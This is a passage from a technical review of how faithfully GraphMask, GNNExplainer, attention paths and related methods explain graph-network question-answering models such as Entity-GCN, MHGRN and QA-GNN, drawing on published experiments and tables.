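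GraphMask avoids the bias by training one gate network on many graphs without giving it the final prediction. In this task, every outer node starts with the same vector, which encodes the two colours in the question. Two black edges therefore carry identical messages, and the gate network cannot distinguish them, so it has to keep all five or drop all five. It keeps both colours because dropping only the blue edges would change the answer to "yes" on graphs where blue edges outnumber black ones, which would increase the penalty for changing outputs.

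GraphMask is less protected against hindsight bias on real questions. Two edges in a WikiHop graph rarely carry identical messages, and by the top layer the node vectors may already contain most of what determines the answer, so a gate network could partly infer the prediction from its inputs. The perfect recall on coloured stars is good evidence that training across examples helps, but it does not show that GraphMask avoids hindsight bias on text.

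*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simplified network, GNNExplainer keeps an edge if strengthening it always raises the score of the predicted class and drops the edge if strengthening it always lowers that score. In the counting task, blue edges lower the score for "more black", so GNNExplainer would tend to drop them along with the irrelevant red ones, even without a penalty on size. It would likewise tend to drop evidence for a wrong candidate in WikiHop.

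*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) points out another problem with GNNExplainer, which always tries to maximise the probability of the prediction, whatever that probability was originally. If a network gave "Sweden" a probability of 0.6, a mask that raises it to 0.99 scores better than one that reproduces the 0.6. GraphMask penalises this kind of change because it compares the masked output with the original.

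### What Entity-GCN used on WikiHop

Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed the GloVe version of Entity-GCN, with three layers of message passing. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, counted over all layers, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. The table shows where the kept edges were. The last three columns are shares of all kept edges.

| Edge type | Share of edges in the graph (%) | Kept, first layer (%) | Kept, second layer (%) | Kept, third layer (%) |
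|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 8.1 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Same document | 13.2 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Coreference | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Complement | 73.5 | 31.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All types | 100 | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |

Match and same-document edges make up about a fifth of the graph but nearly two thirds of the kept edges. The complement edges, which join mentions with no other connection, were useful only in the first layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the network uses them there to pool context initially.

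De Cao and colleagues found that retraining Entity-GCN without coreference edges barely hurt its performance, yet GraphMask kept some of these edges in the first layer. Only 2.3% of the coreference edges it kept duplicated a match edge, compared with 32.4% of all coreference edges, so the network seems to use coreference where matching names fails. The two findings are compatible because GraphMask tested the network without retraining it.

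Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask with five random seeds to check that the gates did not depend on a single training run. Agreement between the runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high enough to trust the overall pattern, but two runs could still disagree about a particular edge on a displayed path.

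They also removed more messages from the trained network to see whether it needed the ones that GraphMask had kept.

| Messages left in the network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 59.0 |
| Those GraphMask kept | 58.6 |
| A random three quarters of those | 55.2 |
| A random half of those | 52.8 |
| A random quarter of those | 47.7 |
| None | 45.2 |
| All except the first layer's | 33.1 |
| All except the second layer's | 41.6 |
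| All except the third layer's | 52.0 |

The steady fall in the first six rows indicates that the kept messages are useful as a group, but not that each is necessary. Nearly unchanged accuracy also does not mean that every answer stayed the same, because newly wrong answers could offset newly right ones.

The trained network scored 45.2% with all messages removed, while the GloVe version that De Cao and colleagues trained without a graph network reached 51.2%. The figures come from different implementations, but the gap is what one would expect if the trained network depended on messages that a new network could learn to do without.

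### The evidence against GNNExplainer's choices

GNNExplainer and integrated gradients gave a very different picture of the same network. The table shows how each method divided its total importance score among the layers.

| Layer | GraphMask (%) | GNNExplainer (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Second | 28.8 | 11.9 | 33.0 |
| Third | 19.6 | 83.8 | 55.7 |

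Removing the first layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26 points, but removing the third layer's lowered it by only 7. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the two methods that favour the third layer are probably unfaithful.

The 26-point drop overstates how much information the first layer supplies, however, because removing every message in the network, including the first layer's, lowered the score by only 14 points. Lost information alone cannot explain why the network did worse with messages in the two upper layers than with no messages at all. The upper layers likely combined vectors unlike any they had received in training, and so spread errors between nodes.

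GNNExplainer's masks give better evidence of the problem, because in most cases they kept only third-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer. This resembles the single black edge, where Sweden may win only because no other candidate still receives messages. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose GraphMask's gates separately for each question, 91.0% of the kept edges were in the third layer and 0.4% in the first. This change in training alone reversed GraphMask's pattern.

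The GraphMask experiments also give a reason to doubt masks like DFGN's, which a network computes as part of its normal operation, as explanations. Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied a second graph network, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence and multiplies every message by a gate between 0 and 1. Removing the messages whose gates were more than one standard deviation below the average took out 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1 points. GraphMask removed at least 84% of the edges from each of the two versions of this network they examined, and F1 fell by less than one point. A low gate value may just rescale a message that the network needs, and the same could be true of a low mask value in DFGN.

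### A chain from the question to the answer

If Entity-GCN reasons in hops, its kept edges should form paths from the entity in the question to the answer, and there is some evidence that they do. GraphMask kept at least one edge connecting a mention of the query entity to the rest of the graph for 92.7% of the questions, even though Entity-GCN already builds the query into every node's starting vector. The share of kept edges on a path from the query entity grew from 11.8% in the first layer to 42.7% in the second and 73.8% in the third, which suggests that information travels outward from the query entity over several layers.

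The kept edges connected the query entity to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases, but they connected it to the average candidate almost as often, in 69.2%. For the question about which country Thorildsplan is in, a path from the park to Sweden would therefore be weak evidence about why the network chose Sweden, since a similar path probably leads to Denmark or Finland.

These paths to other candidates may still contribute to the network's answer. Entity-GCN picks the candidate with the highest score, so a message that lowers Finland's score can help make Sweden the answer, much as the blue edges matter to the count. A faithful explanation would then have to include the messages to Finland, which a single chain from Thorildsplan to Sweden would leave out.

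In the remaining 27.9% of cases, no path of kept edges joined the query entity to the predicted answer. The network must have used something else to reach those answers, such as the query information already in each node's vector or the words around a mention. Shortcuts could account for many of them, since the model that Chen and Durrett tested without any documents scored 59.7% on WikiHop, slightly more than the network that GraphMask analysed.

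The paths that do exist often don't resemble human reasoning. About 74% of them began with a complement edge and continued over one or two match or same-document edges. A complement edge means only that the system found no other relation between two mentions, so it gives the reader nothing to check. In the Thorildsplan example, Stockholm is not a candidate and has no node, so a path might jump from the park to a mention of Sweden in another document, then move to a second mention of Sweden.

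The paths also lack a clear direction. In the second layer, 98% of the kept edges were paired with a kept edge in the opposite direction, as were 79% in the third and 49% in the first. Schlichtkrull and colleagues interpret this as mentions enriching one another's vectors. The evidence fits that description better than a chain of steps, but it doesn't rule out a chain. GraphMask shows whether a message matters but not what it contains, so the messages that reach Sweden could hold the fact about Stockholm while those that reach Finland hold nothing useful. Replacing the messages from Thorildsplan with those from a park in Finland would be a more specific test.

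The results come from one fairly weak model. Entity-GCN gained less from its graph network when ELMo replaced GloVe, so a version with a stronger text encoder might use its edges less or differently.

### Removal creates unfamiliar inputs

Removing edges can also change an answer just because the reduced graph is unlike those the network was trained on. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) show in *GInX-Eval* that this can seriously distort *fidelity* scores, as measures of sufficiency and necessity are usually called in research on graph networks.

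One of their datasets consists of artificial graphs that contain either a house shape or a grid, and the network has to tell which. They ranked the edges in the wrong order, with the irrelevant ones first, and removed them from the top of the list. The trained network's accuracy still fell. When they fine-tuned the network on the reduced graphs before each test, its accuracy fell only when they removed edges of the shapes.

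The researchers also scored explanations by how well the trained network preserved its prediction when given only the selected edges. The deliberately reversed ranking scored best on a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, and a random ranking scored best on another artificial dataset. The top three methods varied by dataset and, on all but one dataset, also depended on whether the researchers deleted the unselected edges or set their weights to zero.

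With fine-tuning, removing random edges did more damage than removing the edges ranked highest by five methods, including integrated gradients and one-at-a-time removal. GNNExplainer did about as well as random selection. These findings cast doubt on many published comparisons, but they don't show which edges the original network used, which is what GraphMask tries to find. Like ROAR, GInX-Eval changes the network, so it measures how much useful information the edges contain.

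GraphMask's learned baselines reduce the problem without retraining the network, since they keep each node's number of neighbours and can take values that do little to disrupt the network's predictions. A graph with 73% of its messages replaced is still an unusual input, but the small change in accuracy suggests that the network still worked on such graphs, at least on average.

### Two meanings of removal

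Even with a fixed network, "removing an edge" can mean different things. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge from silencing its message. For the node that averages 9, 3 and 0, deleting the edge that carries the 9 leaves an average of 1.5, because the network divides the remaining sum by two. Silencing it leaves an average of 1, because the network still divides by three. With a baseline of 3, GraphMask would replace the 9 with a 3, giving an average of 2.

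Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deleting an edge and silencing it are equivalent if a network adds up its messages with weights that do not depend on which other edges exist. The two can differ if the network averages its messages, as Entity-GCN does, or uses attention weights that sum to 1, because deleting one edge then changes the weights of the others.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers built two rankings of edges with integrated gradients, one based on deletion and one on silencing. They removed the top-ranked edges in both ways and recorded how far the network's output fell. In 10 of the 11 usable combinations of dataset and network where the two operations can differ, the comparison between the rankings depended on how the edges were removed. In nine, each ranking scored higher when the test used the operation that had produced it. A fidelity comparison may therefore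 favour the method that shares the test's definition of removal.

Another problem with GNNExplainer in these experiments was that restarting it on the same graph often produced only weakly correlated rankings, so two runs could give different explanations for the same prediction.

Which definition is correct depends on the question. Deletion is suited to finding out what the network would do if two mentions were unrelated. To test whether the network used the information passed between them, which is closer to what a displayed path is meant to show, silencing is the better choice.

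### Scores that contradict each other

Sufficiency and necessity can also rank the same explanations in opposite order. Suppose a text contains two separate routes from Rand Paul to the Ohio River, each two edges long, and either is enough for the network to answer. An explanation that consists of one route is sufficient but not necessary, because the network can still use the other route when the first is removed. An explanation that consists of one edge from each route is necessary, because removing those edges breaks both routes, but it is not sufficient, because each route also needs its other edge.

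Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and *infidelity*, which checks whether importance scores predict how the output changes when the input does. They argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that anyone applying it must decide what an explanation claims about the model and which comparisons would test that claim. By this standard, someone who presents a chain as the model's steps should at least test the effect of removing each link separately, because a score for the whole chain would not reveal a link that the model ignored.

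*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that explanations of graph networks that are highly faithful on one measure may be unfaithful on another. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that graph networks designed to explain themselves can give explanations unrelated to how they choose their labels. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of sensitive information, but they can also arise without an attacker. The paper proposes a new measure that identifies them as unfaithful in both cases.

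### Newer measures

Other recent proposals try to repair or replace fidelity scores. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) tests sufficiency by sampling many subgraphs that contain the explanation and counting how often the prediction stays the same. It tests necessity by sampling subgraphs that lack part of the explanation and counting how often the prediction changes. Sampling avoids relying on one heavily reduced graph, which may be the input least like the training data. The sufficiency test would also penalise the single black edge, because many subgraphs that contain it have more blue edges than black ones.

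Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train new networks to concentrate on the nodes that an explanation selects, then measure how much better these networks do than ordinary ones on data unlike the training set. They reason that true causes should still predict the right answer when other features of the data change. Their study covered 11,200 combinations of models and settings. The score can identify explanations that are correct about molecules or shapes. But if a network relies on a spurious clue, a faithful explanation must name that clue, and it would score poorly on this measure.

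*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) notes that a low fidelity score may reflect a network's poor handling of unfamiliar graphs, and that fidelity can favour explanations with redundant edges. It therefore relies mainly on agreement with human annotations, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Later use in question answering

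The experiments in this later work use molecules, citation networks, online discussions and artificial shapes, where researchers often know which part of the graph determines the label. None of them examines a multi-hop question answering system, and no study appears to have repeated the GraphMask analysis on DFGN, HGN, QA-GNN or any other such model since Entity-GCN.

The method most similar to GraphMask is *RAW-Explainer*, whose task is to predict missing facts in a knowledge graph. It also trains one network to produce masks for many predictions, but it encourages the selected edges to form a connected subgraph. Connected explanations are easier to read, and they may be accurate for a network that does follow paths. For Entity-GCN, this preference could hide one of GraphMask's more informative results, which is that no path of kept edges connects the question to about a quarter of the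 answers.

GraphMask needs little adaptation for the later readers because it works on any trained network that passes messages, but its results would have to be interpreted differently. In DFGN and QA-GNN, information from the text encoder can reach the answer without crossing any edge, and masking messages does not block that route. If GraphMask could replace every message without changing QA-GNN's answer, the attention path displayed for that answer could not be faithful. Any messages that proved necessary would explain only what the graph network added to the text encoder's contribution.

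## Scrambled, shuffled and simplified knowledge graphs

Besides applying GraphMask, researchers have tested KagNet, MHGRN, QA-GNN and similar ConceptNet models by corrupting the knowledge graph, replacing the graph network with a much simpler program, and giving each question another question's graph. In the KagNet abstract, Lin and colleagues write that attention scores make the model "transparent and interpretable" and that its inferences are therefore trustworthy. If a model answers by following the facts on a displayed path, it should do worse when those facts are replaced with nonsense.

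### Corrupting every fact

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two models with ConceptNet, froze them, changed every edge in the graph, and tested them on the result. The models were MHGRN and a relation network, which encodes the short paths between question concepts and answer concepts and pools them with attention. Both used the smaller version of BERT as their text encoder.

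They changed the graph in five ways:

- Swapping exchanges the relations of randomly chosen pairs of edges.
- Replacement gives an edge the relation that a separate scoring model finds least plausible.
- Rewiring connects the first concept of an edge to a concept that was not its neighbour.
- Deletion removes all but ten edges from the whole of ConceptNet.
- Learned replacement uses reinforcement learning to choose among implausible relations. The program earns a reward when the frozen model's answers stay close to the correct ones.

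The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows are for comparison. The second-to-last row is the frozen model with its graph vector replaced by zeros, and the last row is a separately trained model with no graph encoder.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, relation network | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, relation network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ConceptNet | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
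| Swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Deletion | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Learned replacement | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |
| No graph encoder | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |

On OpenBookQA, none of the five changes made much difference. The relation network answered 66.8% of the questions correctly both with all of ConceptNet and with just ten of its edges. The network's 4.8-point lead over the model without a graph encoder therefore cannot come from facts in the graph at test time. It could come from the extra layers, from some benefit of the graph during training, or from chance, since the lead is 24 questions on a test set of only 500.

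Setting the graph vector to zero lowered accuracy by about two points. Lost facts are an unlikely cause, because deleting nearly all the facts had no such effect. Accuracy probably fell because the classifier had never received a vector of zeros in training.

The graph mattered more on CommonsenseQA. Each of the four simple changes removed the whole gain over the model without a graph. After deletion, MHGRN fell 2.4 points below that model, which suggests that it relied on its graph for some answers. Replacing the relations on 60% of the edges was enough to remove MHGRN's gain.

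Learned replacement, however, preserved just over half of the gain in both models, even though the scoring model's average rating of the edges fell from 0.94 to about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question about what type of cards James chose instead of printed ones, the original graph connects "print" to "handwritten" with the sensible relation "Antonym", while the altered graph uses "NotDesires".

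The program was rewarded for good answers, so it searched for nonsensical changes to the graph that happened to suit the model. The result shows that such changes exist, and the simple replacements show that most nonsensical changes do more harm. Still, readers of a displayed path take the relation names at face value, and these models can evidently get much of their benefit from relations whose names make no sense in context.

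### How people rated the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN's attention ranked highest. The raters saw the top path for every answer choice in 30 questions from each test set, all of which MHGRN had answered correctly. They rated each path on two scales from 0 to 1, one for whether it made sense (readability) and one for whether it was relevant to the question and the choice (usability).

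| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readability | CommonsenseQA, usability | OpenBookQA, readability | OpenBookQA, usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned replacement | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Even with the original graph, people found few of the paths useful. On CommonsenseQA, they rated the corrupted paths slightly more useful than the real ones. This difference is probably noise, since the raters agreed only slightly with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.19). The low ratings are partly due to the study's design, because four of the five paths for each CommonsenseQA question led to wrong choices, and a good path from the question to a wrong choice may not exist.

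These ratings measure plausibility, and only the accuracy tests provide evidence about faithfulness. On OpenBookQA, both count against the paths as explanations. The paths convinced few people, and the model kept its accuracy without nearly all of the facts they display.

### A graph network that only counts

Swapping and the two kinds of replacement change relations but leave the same concepts connected. A model could therefore still use the number of connections, even if their meaning were lost. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang and colleagues tested how well a model can perform with such a simple clue.

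"GNN is a Counter? Revisiting GNN for Question Answering" begins by pruning KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN to see which parts are dispensable. The pruning method adds random noise to each weight in the graph network during training and learns how much noise the weight can take without hurting the model's predictions. If there is no limit, the weight contributes nothing and the method removes it. The pruned models were at least as accurate as the originals. MHGRN's accuracy, for example, rose from 71.1% to 72.7% on the CommonsenseQA test set.

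In all three models, pruning could remove the layers that process the concepts' starting vectors. In QA-GNN, it could also remove the relevance scores and most of the weights that compute attention. The part that encodes an edge's relation and the types of the two nodes it joins was much harder to prune. A node's type records only whether its concept comes from the question, the answer choice or neither.

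Without starting vectors, MHGRN's graph encoder cannot distinguish "glue stick" from any other question concept. The names on a displayed path would then not affect the encoder's computation, even though readers rely on them to interpret the path. Because the pruning took place during training, it shows that the models can do without the names but doesn't show that the unpruned originals ignored them.

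Wang and colleagues then built the *graph soft counter*, which keeps a single number for each node and each edge. Like QA-GNN, it has a context node connected to the concepts in the question and the answer choice. A small neural network first gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_{u,v} = \sigma\left(\mathrm{MLP}([t_u;\, r_{u,v};\, t_v])\right)$$

Here $t_u$ and $t_v$ are the types of the two nodes, and $r_{u,v}$ is the relation. Each edge starts with its weight, $e^{(0)}_{u,v} = w_{u,v}$, and each node starts at 0. Two layers of addition follow, with nothing to learn in them:

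$$e^{(k)}_{u,v} = e^{(k-1)}_{u,v} + n^{(k-1)}_u \qquad n^{(k)}_v = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} e^{(k)}_{u,v}$$

In each layer, an edge adds the number of the node it comes from, and a node adds up the edges that arrive. After two layers, the number at the context node $c$ is

$$n^{(2)}_c = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(c)} \left( w_{u,c} + \sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}(u)} w_{t,u} \right)$$

The graph score is a weighted count of the edges that reach the question and answer concepts, plus those concepts' edges to the context node. The model adds it to a score that RoBERTa computes from the text, then picks the choice with the highest total.

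### A count by hand

One example is the question "Where do adults use glue sticks?" with the choices "office" and "desk drawer". In an invented graph for this question, an edge joins "adult" and "glue stick", "office" has an edge to both of them, and "desk drawer" has an edge only to "glue stick". The weights are also invented. An edge between two question concepts has a weight of 0.9 in each direction, an edge between a question concept and an answer concept has a weight of 0.3, and the context node's edges have a weight of 0.

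| | Graph for "office" | Graph for "desk drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| "adult" after layer 1 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.9 |
| "glue stick" after layer 1 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Answer concept after layer 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Context node after layer 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

"Office" gets the higher count because it has one more edge to the question, which adds 0.3 in each direction. The edge between "adult" and "glue stick" has three times the weight, but it adds 1.8 to both counts, so it doesn't affect the choice.

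In the trained counter, too, the largest weights are poor guides to why the model chose an answer, even though it is simple enough to check by hand. Wang and colleagues list the 30 kinds of edge with the highest learned weights and say that a higher weight makes an edge more important. The top nine, with weights from 0.35 to 0.96, all join two question concepts. Such an edge appears in the graph for every answer choice, so it doesn't affect which one the model picks unless a choice repeats a word from the question. Among edges that can normally affect the answer, the highest weight is 0.31, for an answer concept that "is" a question concept. The list has no location relation between a question concept and an answer concept, so a fact placing glue sticks in offices would add less than 0.04 in either direction.

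### What the counter's accuracy implies

Wang and colleagues compared the counter with the earlier systems, using RoBERTa as the text encoder for all of them. They also tried an even simpler method that counts how often each kind of edge occurs and feeds the counts to a small neural network.

| Graph component | Learnable parameters | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.69 | 64.80 |
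| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.01 | – |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| Plain edge counts | – | 73.62 | – |
| Graph soft counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |

QA-GNN's published average on OpenBookQA was 70.5%, but Wang and colleagues found that this figure came from choosing the best version of each model by its test score. When they chose by scores on the development questions instead, the average was 67.8%. With a text encoder that also reads retrieved science facts, the counter scored 86.7% and QA-GNN scored 82.8%.

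The best version of the counter uses only concepts named in the question or the answer choice, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA is 74.5%. Adding intermediate concepts, up to a limit of 256 nodes, gave accuracies between 72.8% and 74.4%. These concepts are the middle steps of a multi-hop path, such as "classroom" between "child" and "schoolroom". Since they did not improve accuracy, a graph component can do well on this dataset without a second hop.

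Wang and colleagues conclude that existing graph networks "may only carry out some simple reasoning such as counting". The accuracies show that counting is enough to match these networks, but not that the networks themselves count. As further evidence, Wang and colleagues report that, among the models built on RoBERTa, the counter's correct answers overlap most with QA-GNN's, less with MHGRN's and least with those of RoBERTa alone. But QA-GNN is also the most accurate of these three models and RoBERTa alone the least, and a more accurate model will share more correct answers with the counter however it works.

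Counting would explain some of Raman and colleagues' results on CommonsenseQA. Deleting edges destroys the count, and randomly changing the relations scrambles its weights. Learned replacement could preserve much of the count by substituting absurd relations with weights similar to the originals.

If QA-GNN does count edges, no single path can faithfully explain its answers. As in the task of comparing black and blue edges, the correct explanation would contain every edge the network counted. For a multiple-choice question, it would also have to include the edges in the graphs of the rejected choices, because the answer depends on which total is highest.

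### Which answers the graph changes

Accuracy also doesn't show which questions a model gets right. In *SalKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared BERT alone with PathGen, a model that adds encoded ConceptNet paths to BERT. Their accuracies on CommonsenseQA were close, at 55.4% and 56.7%, but each model correctly answered many questions that the other got wrong.

| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
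| Both models correct | 46.0% |
| Only PathGen correct | 10.6% |
| Only BERT correct | 9.4% |
| Neither correct | 33.9% |

The models differed in correctness on 20% of the questions, and each was correct on about half of those. Much of the difference could come from training rather than the graph. Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same counter each scored about 74%, but both were correct on only 69% of the questions. Each run therefore got about 5% of the questions right that the other missed, even though the graph was the same.

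Chan and colleagues wanted to teach models when to use the graph and which parts of it to attend to. For the first, they train one model with the graph and one without, and compare the probabilities the two give to each answer choice:

$$s = \begin{cases} p_{\text{graph}} - p_{\text{text}} & \text{for the correct choice} \\ p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{graph}} & \text{for a wrong choice} \end{cases}$$

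The first method marks the graph as useful if its score exceeds a small threshold. Another network then learns to predict these marks and uses its predictions to weight the two models' answers. The second method removes each node or path from the graph in turn, measures how much this hurts the trained model's answer, and marks the most helpful 10%. A new model then learns to attend to the marked parts. A hybrid combines both methods.

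As a control, they also trained models to attend to a randomly chosen 10%. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA with RoBERTa as the text encoder.

| Training | MHGRN | Relation network |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 69.65 | 69.65 |
| Ordinary training with the graph | 73.14 | 71.37 |
| Attention towards the helpful parts | 70.00 | 71.64 |
| Attention towards random parts | 73.09 | 69.08 |
| Learning when to use the graph | 73.64 | 73.11 |
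| Hybrid | 73.37 | 74.13 |

MHGRN scored 3 points higher when trained to attend to random nodes than when trained to attend to helpful ones. Chan and colleagues tested six combinations of text encoder and graph encoder on CommonsenseQA, and random targets did better in three, though by less than half a point in two of those. They suggest that training attention on specific nodes causes overfitting, because it forces the model to use the graph even for questions where it doesn't help. The choice of nodes may also make little difference to MHGRN, which would fit the success of the counter.

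Learning when to use the graph produced the larger gains, but they were modest, at most 2.8 points on CommonsenseQA. The marks this method learns from are made by comparing two separately trained models and are based on what raises the probability of the correct answer. They indicate what a model should use, so they are not faithful explanations. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer would have to identify the facts that misled the model.

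Chan and colleagues also leave the middle concept unnamed in their example paths. One runs from "violin" through $x$ to "relaxing", with the relation "is used for" on both edges. PathGen and the relation network, like MHGRN's layer, encode two-hop paths without using the middle concept.

### The route around the graph

The counter is a simple case of a problem that affects the whole family of models: an explanation drawn from the graph can support a different answer from the one the model gives. Suppose RoBERTa's text score is 1.0 for "office" and 1.8 for "desk drawer". With the counts from the example, the totals are 4.0 and 4.2, so the model answers "desk drawer" although the graph score is higher for "office". An explanation drawn from the graph would show edges that support "office".

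A person can at least compare the counter's two scores, but MHGRN and QA-GNN pass the text and graph vectors to a neural network, which can combine them in any way or ignore one of them. Aglionby and Teufel therefore argue that an explanation from the graph encoder alone is incomplete.

They measured the effect by shuffling the schema graphs, so that each question received graphs made for another question. They reasoned that if the graph encoder can provide a faithful explanation, a large change to its input should have a large effect on the model. They then changed the models in two ways to reduce the text encoder's influence. The first change removes the text vector from the final classifier. The second also freezes the text encoder, so that it represents the question but does not learn to answer it.

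The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, right graphs | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, right graphs | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, unmodified | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| No text vector in classifier | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| Text encoder also frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
| MHGRN, unmodified | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
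| No text vector in classifier | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
| Text encoder also frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

Shuffling made no statistically significant difference for the unmodified models on either dataset. QA-GNN scored higher on OpenBookQA with the wrong graphs. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that explanations from the graph encoder "do not reflect the overall model's operation".

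### What retraining on shuffled graphs can establish

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because Aglionby and Teufel retrained the models for each condition, as their list of separate training lengths confirms. The QA-GNN that scored 69.72% had seen only irrelevant graphs during training, so it could learn to ignore them.

The comparison shows that the architecture can rely entirely on the text encoder, and that the right graphs raise accuracy by about half a point at most. But to find out whether a QA-GNN trained on the right graphs uses them, a researcher would have to freeze the model's weights before shuffling the graphs.

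Raman and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with a weaker text encoder. When the graph changed, their frozen MHGRN lost 1.7 to 6.2 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA and less than 1.1 points on OpenBookQA. Its accuracy therefore depended somewhat on the facts in the graph for the first dataset and hardly at all for the second. The two studies' results agree on OpenBookQA. On CommonsenseQA, testing the frozen model revealed a dependence that retraining would have hidden.

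### The cost of closing the route

The changes to the models are easier to interpret, because they test whether a model can still answer without using the graph. QA-GNN without a text vector in its classifier still answered 60.7% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly with shuffled graphs. The useful information must have come from the text, most likely through the context node. Freezing the text encoder reduced accuracy with shuffled graphs to chance.

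In MHGRN, where text only sets weights, removing the text vector from the classifier was enough on CommonsenseQA, and Aglionby and Teufel recommend this design for future models. The results were less clear on OpenBookQA. With shuffled graphs and a frozen text encoder, MHGRN averaged 36%, well above the 25% expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. Since the graphs were irrelevant, the weights alone probably carried information about the answer in some runs.

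Aglionby and Teufel compare all their results with a chance level of 25%. This is right for OpenBookQA, but CommonsenseQA has five choices, so chance is 20%. The correction changes their finding about MHGRN, whose score of 24.66% with the right graphs they describe as near chance. They suspect that its schema graphs contain no useful information, but the score is almost 5 points above chance, so MHGRN was getting a little from the graphs. The scores of 19.5% to 19.8% with shuffled graphs are at chance, not below it.

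These changes reduce QA-GNN's accuracy from 70.3% to 30.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 63.0% to 40.7% on OpenBookQA. The graph encoder now determines most of the model's correct answers, but an explanation of this weaker model doesn't show how the original reached its answers. The explanation may also be unfaithful to the weaker model, because shuffling shows only that the graph matters as a whole, and the displayed path still comes from attention weights. Aglionby and Teufel suggest replacing attention weights with a method such as GraphMask.

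### Training the graph encoder to agree with the full model

Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024) offer a way to avoid this loss of accuracy in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*. Instead of removing the text vector for good, they run the model twice during training, once complete and once with the text vector masked. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training minimises

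$$D_{JS}\left(P(Y \mid M),\; P(Y \mid M_{\setminus z})\right)$$

where $M$ is the full model, $M_{\setminus z}$ is the model without its text vector, and $D_{JS}$ measures how much their probabilities for the answer choices $Y$ differ. The graph encoder thus learns to reach the same answer as the full model.

Their main measure, *LM-KG fidelity*, is how closely the masked model reproduces the full model's answers. The table gives percentages on the test questions. GreaseLM is a successor to QA-GNN that mixes text and graph information more thoroughly.

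| Model | CommonsenseQA, before | CommonsenseQA, after | OpenBookQA, before | OpenBookQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8 | 98.7 | 45.5 | 98.0 |
| GreaseLM | 40.7 | 98.0 | 62.7 | 99.6 |
| MHGRN | 51.0 | 95.0 | 73.0 | 97.4 |

The paper's text gives QA-GNN's first figure as 75.7, but the reported improvement of 58.9 points fits only the table's figure of 39.8.

The scores before alignment support Aglionby and Teufel's argument without relying on shuffled training. When the text vector is masked, an ordinary QA-GNN reproduces well under half of its original CommonsenseQA answers. Some of the disagreement may arise because masking also gives the model an unfamiliar input.

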